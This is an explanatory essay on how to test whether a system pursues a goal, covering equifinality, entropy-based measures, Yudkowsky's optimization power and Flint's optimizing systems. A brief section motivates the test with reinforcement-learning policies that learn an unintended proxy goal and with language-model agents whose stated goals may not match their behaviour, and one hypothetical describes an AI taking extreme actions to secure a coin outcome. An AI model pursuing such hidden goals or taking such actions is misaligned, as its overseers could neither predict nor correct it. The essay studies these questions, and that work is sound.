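# Same outcome by different paths: testing whether a system is pursuing a goal

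## What the test looks for and where the idea came from

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour serves to bring about some outcome. People judge this every day. For example, if someone finds their usual street closed and takes another one home, we infer that they were trying to get home. Biologists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to turn such judgments into a test. The test is to change where a system starts, or block its way, and see whether it still reaches the same outcome by a different path more often than it would if it had no goal.

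The American philosopher and psychologist William James (1918) gave an early statement of the idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never travel round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what lies in between, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

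James's second comparison was between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog in the same position explores, swims down and comes out around the rim. It moves away from the air for a while in order to reach it, which the bubbles never do. James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of a mind.

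Physiologists of the time applied the same reasoning to frogs with parts of the nervous system missing. As James tells it, acid on the right knee of a headless frog makes the right foot wipe it off. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often wipe with the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James left open whether they were right, but the next chapter of the *Principles* gives some reason for doubt. The wiping movements of such frogs are almost as regular as a jumping-jack's, and an outside observer who judges only by how well an act suits its end may be unable to tell a reflex from a decision.

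### Equifinality

Embryos show the same pattern. In sea urchin experiments that began in the 1890s, the German biologist Hans Driesch found that a normal individual could develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. He concluded that the laws of physics could not explain this and that a soul-like factor must steer development toward the finished organism. In *General System Theory* (1968), Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general systems theory, accepted Driesch's observation but not his explanation. He used the word equifinality for a system's ability to reach the same final state "from different initial conditions and in different ways".

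Von Bertalanffy's explanation depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, one isolated from its surroundings, the initial conditions determine the final state. For example, the amounts of each chemical first put in a sealed flask determine the amounts left at equilibrium. A living body is an open system because matter constantly flows through it. If the flow reaches a steady state, that state need not depend on the initial conditions.

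A system can settle into the same final state from different starting points without anything in it predicting that state. A bath with the tap running and the plug out is a rough example. If water enters at a constant rate *a* and drains at a rate *k* times the depth *x*, the depth changes at the rate *a* − *kx*. It settles at *a*/*k* whether the bath starts empty or full.

The same ending can follow from different beginnings without any foresight, which considerably weakens James's criterion. Convergence alone cannot prove a mind, or even a goal. Krippendorff, whose definition appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, credits von Bertalanffy with the view that equifinality separates organisms from physical devices, and notes that computer models of such behaviour have since made that distinction less clear.

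### Heider and the impression of intention

In *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939), the Austrian-born psychologist Fritz Heider asked how an observer can find out what a moving thing is "really" doing. A particle that passes through points *a*, *b* and *c* may be moving towards an object M, away from an object N, or towards some line at right angles to its course. The track fits all of these descriptions, and watching it again would not help. Heider's solution was to move the particle to a new point, *d*. If it now heads for M, it was moving towards M; if it heads directly away from N, it was moving away from N.

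Heider argued that in animal behaviour, what stays constant is often a distant result rather than the movements that produce it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had conceded that a rat can press a lever in a very large, indefinite number of distinguishable ways, yet the rate of pressing rose and fell lawfully. Some psychologists attributed the variety of movements to the random variation found in every experiment. Heider replied that disorder in the movements cannot explain why the results are orderly.

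Heider also quoted two comparisons that support opposite conclusions. L. T. Hobhouse imagined a visitor from another planet watching a stone roll downhill and a man run for a train. The man goes around an obstacle that stops the stone, and the visitor concludes that very different principles are at work. A. P. Weiss pointed out that practically every raindrop eventually reaches the sea, by whatever route, and held that human purpose is a more complicated case of the same thing. Heider largely accepted Weiss's comparison but thought it understated the role of the gravitational field, which acts on the drop at every point on its path. The field explains the drop's regular arrival without any appeal to purpose.

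In the 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, Heider turned to how people see one another. Heider used equifinality, where the result stays the same although the conditions vary, as the mark of personal causality, meaning that a person brings something about intentionally. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, quote the contrast with impersonal causality, where a wide range of conditions leads to a wide range of effects.

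People readily respond to this cue. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, showed 80 people short videos of two simple box-shaped robots on wheels driving among white cubes. One robot always stopped between the two cubes closest together. The other stopped beside one of the more distant cubes. Viewers rated the first robot higher on agency and capacity for experience. They also rated it higher on efficiency and learning, although the experimenters had meant to vary only equifinality. A person controlled both robots remotely throughout, so any goal they appeared to pursue was that person's. A test for goal pursuit therefore needs stronger evidence than viewers' impressions.

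### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, recast the idea in terms of prediction in the 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence". The main example is a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to predict the next move will make the same guess whichever of the two is to play. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore doesn't change which moves this observer expects, but it does lead the observer to put more probability on final positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The observer can make this forecast by knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve and trusting that he is good enough to achieve it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had named this way of predicting the intentional stance.

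How unpredictable Kasparov's moves are depends partly on the observer. Another grandmaster would foresee many more of them, but Kasparov's play would be just as purposeful. A test therefore needs routes that actually differ from one run to another, not just routes that surprise the observer. Chess provides both varied routes and obstacles, because the opponent answers every move by trying to prevent the win.

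### The basic terms

Suppose a woman cycles to the railway station every morning and a neighbour records her trips. Each trip is a run, and its *path*, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in it, such as the streets she passes through and the turns she makes. The *outcome* is the feature of the world that the observer chooses to compare when the runs end. The neighbour might choose "at the station" or "on platform 2", and the choice matters because trips that all end at the station can end on different platforms. Runs *converge* when they end in the same outcome or in a small set of outcomes.

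Her *policy* is the rule by which she chooses an action in each situation. It may include chance, such as turning left at the church on about half of all mornings. A *perturbation* is a change imposed on her or her surroundings before or during the trip, such as a closed bridge. *Compensation* is a response that cancels the perturbation's effect on the outcome, such as riding to the next bridge.

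The *baseline* is the behaviour to expect if she were pursuing no goal. In a village where every road ends at the station, a person who turned at random would end up there too, so her arrival gives the neighbour almost no evidence that she was trying to get there. Her arrival is much better evidence in a large city, where random turns would be unlikely to lead to the station. Choosing a baseline is harder than it looks, because "no goal" might mean turning at random at every corner or repeating yesterday's turns from memory, which would lead to quite different places.

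A computer program could take her place, steering a bicycle through a simulated town. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each arrival at the station. A training procedure adjusts its policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely. A *language-model agent*, by contrast, is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, run in a loop in which it chooses actions, such as calls to software tools, and sees their results. Asked to buy the cyclist's train ticket, it might open the railway's website, find the site down, and try another seller.

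### Three reasons why paths differ

Suppose the neighbour's twenty recorded trips all took different paths and all ended at the station. How strongly this suggests that the neighbour was trying to get there depends on why the paths differed.

A system may reach the same outcome by different paths only because chance varies the path. Imagine a clockwork toy that carries fifteen cards, ten marked "one block north" and five marked "one block east". Each morning it leaves the same door, shuffles the cards and carries out the moves in order. The moves can come in 3,003 different orders, so the toy will rarely repeat a path. If the station lies ten blocks north and five blocks east of the door, the toy will arrive there every time, even though nothing in the toy depends on where the station is. It ends in the same place because the starting point and the sum of the moves are always the same. Watching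 it for a thousand more mornings from the same door would add no evidence that it is pursuing anything.

The paths may instead differ because the runs begin in different places. If the toy starts one block further east, it finishes one block east of the station, but the cyclist still reaches the station when setting out from a friend's house. This is the case of Heider's particle at point *d*. Varying the starting point separates a fixed routine from behaviour that depends on the destination, but it does not separate the cyclist from a ball in a bowl, which also comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it starts.

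Another test is to block the route. If a street is closed, the toy runs into the barrier, loses a move and ends up short. The cyclist goes round, even if the detour first takes her further from the station. This is the more demanding check. James's filings reach the magnet from any nearby part of the table, but a card in the way stops them. Even a rolling ball will get past a pebble, though, and the cyclist could be following a memorised routine if she has ridden the detour a hundred times. Getting round an unfamiliar obstacle that requires a real change of course is therefore much stronger evidence of a goal than getting round a familiar one.

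Alex Flint's later definition of an optimizing system also uses new starting points and perturbations. Random variation under identical conditions deserves far less weight, unless the system has to correct for it. Suppose the cyclist daydreams, takes a wrong turn and then corrects it. Without the correction she would have ended up somewhere else, so the slip serves the same purpose as a deliberate perturbation. Any source of variation should be judged by whether the outcome would have changed if the behaviour had not adjusted. Shuffling the toy's cards fails this test because it never changes the outcome. If a language-model agent runs twenty times on one task under identical conditions, and its runs differ only through the randomness in how the model picks its words, the variation may be like shuffling the cards. The agreement among the endings would not count for much until someone showed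 that the differences needed correcting.

### Why AI researchers want the test

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward and the training procedure produces the policy, but many policies can earn the same reward. Suppose that every simulated town in training has a clock tower next to the station. A policy that heads for the station and a policy that heads for the tower earn the same reward, so nobody can tell them apart using records from those towns. In a new town where the tower is across the river from the station, the two policies lead to different places. An agent following the second policy may skillfully make its way to the tower, even finding routes around closed bridges, although nobody specified the tower as a goal.

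Inspecting the policy directly is difficult because, in a modern system, it consists of a very large number of learned numerical values, none of them labelled "goal". A language-model agent can describe its goal in words, but that description is also behaviour and may not match what the agent does when conditions change. A test based on outcomes relies on neither inspection nor the agent's description, but it does need a candidate outcome to examine. Heider's point that any motion has infinitely many possible descriptions applies here, because a researcher who considers only the station has no reason to move the tower.

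## Turning the idea into a quantity

The most direct way to measure "same outcome, different paths" would be to record many runs and compare how unpredictable the paths and the outcomes are, but this would classify nearly everything as goal-directed. A system would qualify if its outcomes were more predictable than its paths, which is true even of a falling leaf.

*Entropy* is the standard measure of unpredictability. If there are *N* equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ *N* bits, so a coin toss has 1 bit and the roll of an eight-sided die has 3. If some possibilities are more likely than others, the entropy is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of whichever one occurs. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

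A man walks through a town whose streets form a square grid. He starts at the corner (0,0) and takes eight steps, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to go one block right or one block up. He has 256 equally likely paths, so his path has an entropy of 8 bits. He can finish at only nine corners, from (8,0) to (0,8), and the middle ones are much more likely, because 70 paths lead to (4,4) and only one to (8,0). The entropy of his final position is 2.54 bits. His destination is therefore more predictable than his route, even though he isn't trying to reach any particular corner.

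### The end is part of the path

A full record of a path includes its last point, so anyone who knows the path also knows where it ended. The entropy of the path therefore splits into two parts:

H(path) = H(end) + H(path | end)

The second part is the average uncertainty that remains about the path once you know the end. It cannot be negative, so H(end) ≤ H(path) for every system. For the coin-tosser, the two parts are 2.54 and 5.46 bits. For the leaf, the record of the whole fall includes the landing spot, so the landing spot cannot be harder to predict than the whole record.

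The size of the gap doesn't help much either. If the man takes 100 steps instead of eight, the entropy of his path rises to 100 bits, but the entropy of his final position rises only to about 4.4 bits, so by this measure he would look more purposeful the longer he wandered. Even an end entropy of zero doesn't prove on its own that he has a goal, because the observer chooses what to record. An observer who records only the man's distance from his starting point, counted in blocks along the streets, will get eight after every eight-step walk.

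The comparison is informative only if the observer adds something to it, such as a baseline for how much the outcomes would vary without a goal, a record of how the entropy changes over time, or a perturbation.

Now suppose that a woman sets out from the same corner and wants to reach (4,4). She chooses evenly among the 70 eight-step paths that lead there. Her path has an entropy of 6.13 bits and her final position has none. With the coin-tosser as the baseline, the entropy of her final position is lower by 2.54 bits and the entropy of her path by only 1.87, so she keeps most of the freedom in how she gets there. The difference also shows up in where each of them might be during the walk:

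| Entropy of position (bits) | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 2.33 | 2.54 |
| Goal-seeker | 0 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 0 |

The man's possible positions keep spreading out, while the woman's spread out until halfway and then draw together again. Coin-tossing would not produce her pattern, but the card-shuffling clockwork toy, given four "right" cards and four "up" cards, would match her figures at every step, because the 70 orders of its cards produce the same 70 paths.

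### Many starting points, few endings

Varying the starting point distinguishes the toy from the woman. Suppose each walk is equally likely to begin at any of the nine corners where both coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. The starting position has an entropy of 3.17 bits. If the woman takes as many steps as she needs and stops on arrival, the entropy of her position falls to zero. The toy always finishes four blocks right and four blocks up from where it began, so the entropy of its position stays at 3.17 bits. The entropy of the coin-tosser's position rises, because his tosses add to the uncertainty about where he started.

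*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) made this fall in entropy the defining feature of pursuing a goal. A football can be anywhere in a stadium and still end up in the net, and a self-driving car can reach the same car park from anywhere in the city. In each case, many initial states lead to few final ones. A single trip is not enough to show this for the car, so an observer must see it arrive from arbitrary places and in varying traffic. Samengo also argued that, conversely, an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls, and that the goal is the small set of states in which the system ends up.

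This seems to conflict with the basic laws of physics, which are reversible. In principle, a complete description of the present allows someone to work out the past, so information about the starting point cannot vanish. Samengo's answer is that it moves outside whatever the observer has defined as the system. Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. The entropy of the gas has fallen, and an observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon has had to remember where each molecule came from. If the observer counts its memory as part of the system, the entropy hasn't changed.

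The same thing happens in the grid town. Once the woman reaches (4,4), nobody can tell from her position where she started, so she is a system that loses information about its past. If she kept a diary of her turns, the woman and diary together would keep that information, because anyone could retrace the turns back to her starting corner.

Samengo concluded that agents exist only for observers, who draw the boundary in a way that makes a goal appear. That seems too strong as a verdict on the test. The observer chooses the boundary, but whether the entropy inside it falls is a matter of fact, and the toy's nine end points stay apart however they are described. The converse claim is a more serious difficulty because it makes goals very easy to attribute. Samengo partly addressed this by adding that people ascribe purpose only where they see no obvious source of order, or where tracking that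 source would take too much effort. If the demon stopped working on some days, the theory that the gas has the goal of shrinking would start making bad predictions, and an observer would need a better one.

### Optimization power

Entropy describes a whole collection of runs, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a score for a single outcome, based on how hard it would be to do as well by chance. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a way of measuring how large any group of outcomes is. The score is log₂ of one divided by the share of the total made up of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. Each extra bit halves that share, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

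The woman's best outcome is (4,4), and the other corners get worse the further they are from it. Of the coin-tosser's 256 paths, 70 end at (4,4), so he would get there by chance 27% of the time. Reaching (4,4) is worth log₂(256/70), or 1.87 bits. This equals the difference between the two path entropies, because the woman has limited herself to 70 of the 256 paths. Finishing at (5,3) or (3,5) is worth only 0.49 bits, since 71% of the paths end at least that close to (4,4).

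An outcome gets the same score regardless of who or what produced it. The coin-tosser also scores 1.87 bits whenever he reaches (4,4), and he averages 0.75 bits over all his walks. But he is unlikely to reach it repeatedly. The chance that he would do so ten times in a row is about one in 428,000, which corresponds to 18.7 bits. The extra bits are stronger evidence against coin-tossing, but they don't mean that a walker who arrives ten times has become better at arriving. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed this problem with a puzzle-solving machine, which would seem to grow more powerful just by solving the puzzle twice.

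Optimization power measures how narrow the target is, rather than effort or skill, so no walk to (4,4), however difficult, can earn more than 1.87 bits. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin and then build a structure around a star to power an endless search for signs that the coin had survived, and it would still earn no more than about one bit.

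A high score can be evidence against a goal. According to a further comment, if every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. In the grid town, a finish at (5,3) scores 0.49 bits, yet the woman never finishes there unless something disturbs her. It is safer to compare how probable the exact result is if the system has the goal with how probable it is if the system doesn't.

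Yudkowsky also said that attributing a goal to a system is useful when an observer who disturbs the system can no longer predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The improvement in prediction must also be large enough to justify assuming a mind with particular preferences. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) later applied a related idea by scoring how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy's choices.

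### Choosing what to compare with

All of these figures depend on using the coin-tosser as the baseline. If people without a goal tended to go right three times out of four, only 8.7% of them would reach (4,4), and arriving would be worth 3.53 bits. If they alternated between right and up out of habit, they would all reach it, and arriving would be worth 0 bits.

The LessWrong wiki's summary of Yudkowsky's measure, which *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) reproduces, takes as its baseline the probability that the goal would come about without the optimizing process. This is hard to apply here because, with the woman gone, nobody walks to (4,4), so the probability is zero and her score is infinite. To get a usable number, we have to decide what takes her place. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raised a similar doubt about the phrase "a million random tries", since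 it isn't clear what counts as one try.

Alex Altair, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, discussed this choice of baseline in a series of drafts. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair described space probes landing on a foggy planet and rolling towards one another. This would surprise an observer who assumed the surface was smooth, but they would expect it once they learned that the planet has craters. For a rocket returning from the planet to Earth, the baseline might treat every location in the surrounding space as equally likely, or only the places that the rocket could reach with its fuel. The more the observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes. Altair concluded that there isn't always one objective way to measure optimization, and that the result depends on how one answers the question "the optimization is surprising, with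 respect to what expectation?"

Some systems move up or down the ranking by default, as in the village where every road ends at the station. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) introduces a further measure for such systems, called "counterfactual optimization".

The observer also has to choose the target, and choosing it after the walk can make the score badly misleading. Suppose the coin-tosser finishes at (6,2) and someone then says that (6,2) was his goal. Only 28 of the 256 paths end there, so his walk scores 3.19 bits, more than the woman's scored for reaching (4,4). If he finishes at (8,0) and that is named as his goal, his walk scores 8 bits. *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) presents this as a paradox. If any ranking of outcomes is allowed, every system looks like a strong optimizer for whatever state it ended in.

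Altair's solution comes from probability theory. A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads 20 times in a row as to produce any other particular sequence of 20 tosses. Twenty heads is still suspicious because a simple rival explanation, a coin that always lands heads, would make it certain. For a jumbled sequence, the rival would have to be a coin that always produces that exact sequence. There are about a million such possible coins, one for each sequence, so each is very unlikely beforehand. That low starting probability cancels the advantage of fitting the result perfectly.

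On the grid, we can calculate how much not knowing the target weakens the evidence for a goal. Suppose a walker either tosses coins or heads for the same one of the nine possible end points every time, with each equally likely to be the goal. The probability of finishing at (4,4) is 1/9 for a walker with a goal and 70/256 for a coin-tosser, so a single arrival there favours coin-tossing by about 2.5 to 1. The probability of three arrivals out of three is still 1/9 for a walker with a goal but only about 1/49 for a coin-tosser, so that result favours a goal by more than 5 to 1. Repeated arrivals can therefore make up for not naming the target in advance. But they are evidence only against coin-tossing, and the card-shuffling toy would pass the same test just as easily.

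In general, Altair suggested giving more credence to explanations that a shorter computer program could express. The length of the shortest program that produces a given result is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The binary digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program generates them, so a coin whose flips matched them would be very suspicious. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so this is an ideal rather than a laboratory method. As more practical checks, Altair mentioned looking inside the system for a stored criterion and testing whether the system still favours the same outcome in other environments.

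### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. Flint's definition centres on robustness to interference, whereas Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the final state was.

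One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone changes the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, if someone knocks down a wall on a building site, the crew rebuilds it and the finished house still matches the plan. Billiard balls in motion are different, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

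The basin always has a limit, which is easy to misjudge. The program's basin is smaller than Flint described, since he included every number the computer can represent. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −√2, where the expression (*x*² − 2)² has a second minimum. Overwriting it with 100 makes the guesses grow without limit, because the adjustments in his code are too large for numbers of that size.

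In the grid town, the target is (4,4), and the woman can still reach it from any corner where neither coordinate is above 4. Suppose that on one randomly chosen step, a gust of wind pushes the walker up instead of right, or right instead of up. The woman then continues from where she is, choosing with equal probability among the paths that still lead to the target. The toy follows its remaining cards.

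| | Coin-tosser | Card-shuffling toy | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy, undisturbed (bits) | 8 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| End entropy, undisturbed (bits) | 2.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches (4,4) undisturbed | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Reaches (4,4) after one wrong step | 27% | 0% | 80% |

Without wind, the toy and the woman looked identical. With wind, the toy always misses by one corner. The woman can correct any wrong step in the first half of the walk, but a wrong step after she has used up all her steps in one direction carries her past the target for good. The coin-tosser's chances stay the same because reversing a coin toss doesn't change its odds.

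Flint treated robustness as a matter of degree, which depends on how many aspects of a system can be disturbed, and by how much, before it fails to reach its target. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street but not if someone scrambles its software. He also asked whether a small change could give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different room while avoiding obstacles just as well. No change that small would send a rolling ball to a different valley. Biologists have developed two related scores. Persistence measures how well organisms recover from disturbances, and plasticity measures how many starting points lead them to the same end.

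### Objections to the definition

A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation puts the system in a new configuration. If that configuration is inside the basin, the system will by definition still reach the target. If it is outside, the definition doesn't require the system to reach the target. Without the clause, the definition describes an *attractor*, a familiar concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time, and Flint acknowledged that the two ideas are close.

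The logic is right, but the clause is still useful to an experimenter. The toy also has a basin, made up of every combination of position and remaining cards that adds up to (4,4), and it stays there unless something disturbs it. Perturbations make the experimenter test configurations that ordinary runs never reach, and the toy's weakness appears only in those configurations.

The word "small" in Flint's definition causes more trouble, because a target set can be small only relative to something, and comparing sizes requires a measure over configurations. Arriving at (4,4) in the grid town scores 3.17 bits if we count it as one of nine possible end points, and 4.64 bits if we count it as one of the 25 corners in the woman's basin. Counting paths gave 1.87 bits. Yudkowsky's score also needs such a measure, but he listed it as an ingredient, whereas Flint's definition leaves it implicit.

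Irrelevant detail can also inflate the basin. Suppose the woman sets out with a slate that could hold any of a million scribbles, and she wipes it clean at every corner. There are now a million times as many starting configurations, and they all lead to a clean slate at (4,4). The target is a million times smaller relative to its basin, even though she is no better at finding her way.

Flint's discussion of the universe offers a partial reply. Flint concluded that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. It is drifting towards maximum disorder, but almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that state, so the target set nearly fills the basin. This suggests treating smallness as a matter of degree, with no fixed cut-off. This still requires a way to count arrangements. Physics has a standard method for atoms, but there is no agreed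 equivalent for the streets of a town or the files on a computer.

The same reviewer questioned the sharp line between target configurations and all the others. With a strict target set, finishing at (5,3) is as complete a failure as finishing at (8,0), although the first is a near miss. Flint had the same problem with the example of a person trying to make money, who has no final target because there is always a larger bank balance to aim for. A ranking like Yudkowsky's handles both cases better, but as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains, it records only which states are better, so the states in a run have no meaningful average. Someone has to choose whether to report the best, the worst or the median state instead.

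The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer towards an outcome in many worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The woman already knows the grid, so a stronger test would put her in an unfamiliar town with dead ends and one-way streets and see whether she could still find the corner she wanted. Flint's definition deliberately includes a ball rolling into a valley and a tree growing to its full height, but he did not claim that every optimizing system is an agent.

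## Systems that converge without pursuing anything

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it up the side, it comes back. The ball therefore passes two checks that the card-shuffling toy failed, because it reaches the same end from new starting points and recovers from a disturbance. Yet few people would say that it is trying to reach the bottom.

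A gas behaves similarly. If someone opens a canister in the corner of a sealed box, the gas spreads until it is about equally dense everywhere. If a fan drives it to one side, it spreads out again once the fan stops. This case is easier to dismiss than the ball because, as with Flint's universe, the target is not narrow. Suppose the box held only 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. The left half would contain between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time, so reaching that state scores only 0.05 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The same argument does not apply to the ball, because the bottom of a bowl is a small part of the bowl.

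In 2018, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan added the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions on which a system optimizes for something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system, or with the system's parts randomly rearranged. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with the cap on, but the cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep the water in. Flint's definition excludes it because the cap holds water in but never brings back water that has spilled. Yudkowsky's also excludes it, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "something that wants the water to stay". Filan therefore offered a more complicated example, his own liver, which isn't optimizing his bank balance even though he would earn nothing without it.

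In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan shows that the same definitions can also miss a real goal. He imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so these definitions imply that he isn't playing to win.

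### Overbreadth

In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Such a definition could cover both a woodpecker hunting for grubs and a homing torpedo, without attributing thoughts to the torpedo or supposing that a future event causes a present one. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) traces the approach to Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite. Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour in relation to its target in order to reach it. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of such a system is plasticity, the ability to move towards its goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the ability to recover from disturbances.

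The ball has both properties, as do a pendulum slowed by friction and almost anything else that settles down. The definition therefore covers many things it was meant to leave out. Philosophers call this fault overbreadth. Mark Bedau, who calls it the equilibrium problem, discusses it at length in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

Bedau and Nagel both objected to saying that all these things have goals, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. It would also give broken systems the wrong goals. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a faulty sensor and holds the room at 30, its goal would be 30.

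Another option is to make a settling system's goals depend on whether people care where it settles. Undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and the ball would have one as soon as somebody cared where it stopped.

### Parts that correct for one another

Nagel's own solution was to look at how the system is organised. In a goal-directed system, separate parts respond to one another, so that when a disturbance changes one part, others change in a way that protects the goal. When a ship turns, the direction of its sound changes, and the parts of the torpedo chasing it respond together by moving the rudder. A thermostat meets this requirement because an open window cools the sensor, which switches on the heater. A woman walking home also meets it because her legs correct for what her eyes show her, but the ball doesn't because it has no parts that respond to one another in this way.

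Nagel also required the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. It is not obvious which variables he meant, so Bedau tried several readings.

If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing. If it needs two independent forces pulling it back, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes one of Nagel's standard examples, the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level, not to each other. If the disturbance and the correction must be independent, every working thermostat fails, because a thermostat works by matching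 the correction to the disturbance.

Nagel later allowed the parts of a goal-directed system to vary together, as long as this came from the system's own organisation and not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the match between spread and speed depends on the connection. Bedau replied that a ball in a bowl also stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl, so its return depends on organisation too.

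The last proposal was that a system pursues a goal only if the link between disturbance and correction is not simple or direct. Bedau answered that a pendulum would still have no goal even if the temperature of its rubber band depended on how many vehicles were on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau proposes instead that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. If an animal had a ball and bowl as an organ of balance, the ball would roll exactly as it does in a kitchen, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. A thermostat also meets this criterion, because it benefits the household. The criterion fits people less well, because they sometimes pursue things that only harm them. It would also make a purely behavioural test impossible, since the ball moves the same way whether or not anything benefits.

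### An internal programme

The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for the difference inside the system. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that, for Mayr, a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows an evolved programme, by which he mainly meant instructions in DNA. The programme exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to cause the present. People pass this test because Mayr allowed for "open" programmes that learning can modify. The ball fails because only natural laws govern its motion.

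The thermostat is harder to classify. It has no DNA, but Mayr wanted to include some machines, such as clocks. Nagel objected that if Mayr consistently excluded automatic processes, he would have to exclude clocks too, and the same reasoning applies to thermostats.

Nagel also argued that being controlled by a programme is not enough to make a process goal-directed. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) recounts Nagel's counterexample, the knee-jerk reflex, which runs under a programme but lacks the persistence of a goal-directed process. Nagel's main objection was that people judge whether an animal has a goal without seeing any programme. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. That is a fair reply to Nagel's philosophical argument, but it doesn't help an experimenter, who needs a way to tell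 whether a process is goal-directed.

Okasha rejects Mayr's view for a different reason. The activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings, so the genome is not much like a fixed set of instructions. He thinks a better candidate for what makes a system goal-directed is an inner state that represents the goal, which the system can compare with its current state. A thermostat's setting might count as such a state, but nothing in the ball does.

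However, a system's behaviour can be a poor guide to the process that produces it. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction from moment to moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether it can see horizontal lines, even though it seems to scan the terrain before setting off, as if planning a route. James would probably have classed the spider with Romeo, but a successful detour does not show that the animal planned it.

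### A matter of degree

Flint avoided the problem by counting the ball as an optimizing system and treating robustness as a matter of degree, which puts the three examples in a sensible order. The ball recovers from a push and little else. A thermostat keeps a room warm despite open windows and cold nights, but not if the heater breaks. A person whose heater breaks can light a fire, put on a coat or go to a neighbour's house. Changing the ball's target requires a different bowl, while the thermostat needs only a turn of the dial and the person perhaps a few words.

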